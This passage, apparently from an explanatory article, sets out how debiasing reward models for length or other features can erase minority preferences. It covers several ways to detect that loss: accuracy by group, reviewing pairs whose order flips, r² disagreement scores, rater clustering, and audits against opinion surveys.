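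They also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all answers and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of general instructions, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers.

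A correlation across all prompts can hide these biases. Suppose one prompt has a 100-word answer that scores 1 and a 200-word answer that scores 0, and another has a 300-word answer that scores 1.5 and a 400-word answer that scores 0.5. The overall correlation between length and score is zero, yet the shorter answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Only these differences within a prompt affect a policy, because it chooses among answers to the same prompt.

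The effects on answer quality were mixed. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, in which Fein and colleagues deleted a length direction from the reward model's activations, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, including the one by Bu and colleagues. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained policy's results, but their developers did not report what happened to other biases. The remaining 13 had no test of the true reward after policy training. None of the 30 papers contained enough evidence to show that the correction succeeded, although many of the methods may have worked.

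### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume one true reward, but when groups disagree, the same correction can be a success for one group and an overcorrection for another. In the version of the Pell Grant example where low-income students gain only 2 points, removing the information raises the average benefit, so it counts as a success even though it harms a fifth of users. Classifying the outcome separately for each group would avoid this, but the auditor would need to know who belongs to which group.

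The theorems also don't rule out finding a lost preference by auditing labelled pairs. In the overcorrection case of the proof, the corrected reward gives quality the same weight as the original did. The policy's answers get worse only because length and quality were correlated in the starting policy. If a correction had removed the preference for quality from the reward model, labelled pairs that differed in quality would have revealed it. Developers therefore need labelled pairs to check what the reward model still prefers, and a trained policy's answers to check what users will get.

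### Accuracy by group

When developers know which raters hold a preference, they can compare the reward model's accuracy on those raters' pairs before and after debiasing. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) show in *PAFO* how much developers can miss if they look only at overall accuracy. They assigned each user in the DSP dataset one of five preference types. Three types had 5% of users each, and the other two had 25% and 60%.

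| Reward model | All users | Three minority types | Two majority types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Trained further on minority data only | – | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 78.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The ordinary model was worse than chance for the minority even without debiasing. A comparison before and after debiasing could therefore show little change for these users because ordinary training had already reversed their preferences. The model trained further on minority data is a better reference point. Its accuracy of 82.7% shows that the minority's choices were consistent enough to learn.

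PAFO trains a specialised model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the specialised models' score differences. It needs group labels only during training. Two other methods designed to adapt to individual users scored only 31% and 34% for the minority, so a developer can't assume that personalisation has protected these preferences.

Measuring accuracy by group misses lost preferences that don't follow the recorded groups. If 5% of the people in every age group want the exceptions spelled out, the loss can be as hard to see in each group's average as in the overall average. Dividing users more finely leaves fewer pairs in each group and produces more false alarms. Testing 40 groups at the 5% significance level would flag about two by chance, even if none had changed.

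### Reviewing pairs that changed order

A developer who doesn't know the groups can score the same pairs of responses with the reward models from before and after debiasing, then ask people to examine the pairs whose order changed. As in Hooker and colleagues' pruning study, this requires a copy of the earlier model but no labels.

Lost preferences can be concentrated in the flipped pairs. In a test set of 10,000 pairs, the losses in the opening example would require at least 250 flips among the 500 pairs that the preference decides. The gain on the other 9,500 pairs would require at least 285 flips. The lost preference could therefore account for almost half of the flipped pairs, although it decides only 5% of all pairs.

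Retraining a reward model also flips some pairs at random. If this added another 1,000 flips, the lost preference would account for only about 16% of all flips. Developers can estimate the number of random flips by training several models in the same way with different random seeds.

Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their judgments. A reviewer from a high-income family might approve of a flip that removes information about the Pell Grant, while a low-income student would object. If possible, the reviewers should be the people who made the original choice, and they should be asked whether they still stand by it.

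Reviewing only pairs whose order flips misses preferences that weaken without flipping any pair. Suppose debiasing reduces the score advantage of an answer that warns about a dangerous combination of medicines from 2.9 points to 0.4. The answer still scores higher than an otherwise equal one without the warning. But if the starting policy gives the warning 1% of the time and β is 0.5, the trained policy would give it 2% of the time instead of 77%. Developers should therefore also review the pairs whose score differences change most, after putting both reward models' scores on the same scale.

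### Measuring disagreement with r²

Distributional preference learning, the method by which Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of scores, can show where raters disagree without requiring anyone to know why. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²))

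Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

The r² measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

r² = variance of the means/(variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

If the means have a variance of 4 and the average answer has a variance of 1, r² is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the share due to hidden context.

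Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on the two halves of HH-RLHF, separately and together.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so the measure detected the conflict without information about which criterion applied. But no single value separates data with a conflict from data without one, since r² was 0.53 for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer therefore needs a comparison dataset, with the same version of the method used for both.

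This measure can't distinguish a minority preference from carelessness, because both count as hidden context. It can also improve when label cleaning removes a minority preference. If a developer removes every choice in favour of the Pell Grant information, the remaining raters agree more closely and r² should rise. The method is therefore more useful on the original data, where the answers with the widest ranges can serve as a list of preferences to check after debiasing.

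Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the ranges to make reward models more cautious, by scoring each answer at the lowest 1% of its range. With the fixed list of scores, this reduced how often the model scored the harmful answer higher on jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the same method would hurt the minority in the Pell Grant example. Including the grant information makes an answer slightly worse for most users, and the bottom of the range reflects only that effect. The model would therefore give a higher score to an answer that leaves the grant out, however much the information helps the other users.

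### Separating a minority from noise

Patterns of agreement between raters can help separate minority preferences from mistakes. Suppose two raters each disagree with the majority on 30% of pairs. They agree with each other on 58% of pairs if their disagreements are independent mistakes, but on all pairs if their disagreements come from a shared minority preference.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use such patterns to combine raters' choices:

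1. Every rater labels every pair, with +1 for one option and −1 for the other.
2. The method calculates how strongly each rater's choices vary with every other rater's.
3. The main pattern in these covariances (their leading eigenvector) gives each rater a weight.
4. The weighted sum of the choices determines the combined label for each pair.

In one test, 15 simulated users compared the movements of a simulated hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights separated the two groups. In a larger crowd of 110 majority and 40 minority users, a clustering method found the two groups without needing the number of groups as an input. Combining the labels within each group gave the wrong label for about 1% of pairs in the minority group and none in the majority group.

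With more training, the robot learned to move forward and jump high at the same time. The same movements then satisfied both groups, and the clustering method found only one group. The method therefore detects disagreement only about the options users compare, and can miss other differences in what they want. If a chatbot never mentions the Pell Grant, comparisons of its answers won't reveal which users want to hear about it.

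A minority that disagrees with the majority only occasionally would also be harder to find. Suppose the crowd has 11 perfectly consistent majority raters and four others who each disagree with them on 30% of pairs. Each of the four gets about 56% of a majority rater's weight if they share a preference, and about 43% if they make independent mistakes. A developer could confuse the two cases because these weights are so close, and would also need to check how often the four agree with each other.

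Chhan and colleagues assume that a majority of raters share one reward, and they need to know which rater made each choice. Preference datasets often lack rater identifiers or have only one label per pair. They also tested the method only on simulated users. Where suitable data exist, though, clustering can supply the group labels needed to compare accuracy by group. Developers would have to cluster the original labels, because cleaning may have removed the disagreements.

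### Reading a trained policy's answers

Some losses appear only after policy training, as in the overcorrection case in Lamparth and colleagues' proof. To find them, a developer can train one policy on the original reward and another on the debiased reward, then have people compare the two policies' answers to the same prompts. Counting known features in the answers helps, but people also need to read them, because the lost quality may not be one of the features counted.

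Whether a reviewer notices a lost preference depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 calls for a warning about medicines, a reviewer who reads answers to 500 random prompts has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one such case. Developers can add prompts about medicines, but only if they already suspect that warnings might disappear.

A quality can disappear from the policy's answers because debiasing removed it from the reward model or because of preference collapse. Comparing the reward model's scores for answers with and without the quality can distinguish these causes.

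### Preferences that no rater recorded

None of these tests can easily detect a preference that never entered the data. If no low-income student rated the chatbot's answers, there are no pairs from that group to test and no disagreement for r² or clustering to reveal. If neither reward model ever favoured the grant information, no pair will flip because of it. A person reading the policy's answers might notice the omission, but only if they already knew why the information mattered.

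Developers need an outside source of preferences to find such gaps. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with public opinion surveys. For each survey question, a reward model scores every answer, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The paper then measures how closely these shares match each demographic group's answers. The largest survey dataset covered 493 questions and 60 groups.

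The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. An audit like this can reveal a poor match with a group that contributed no preference pairs. Developers who compare scores from before and after debiasing should first put them on the same scale, because multiplying every score by a constant changes the calculated shares.

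Differences between groups can also come from the survey data. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of language models used as judges. Some groups had several annotators for each item, while others often had only one, so a model either matched that person's answer or missed it. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen annotation per group, many of the gaps between groups shrank, and a few changed direction.

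Surveys of opinions also don't measure what people need from an assistant. In Elle's audit, people with incomes below $30,000 were among the better-matched groups, but the match was on views about topics such as politics and science. It doesn't show whether the same reward models would favour an answer that explains how to pay for college.
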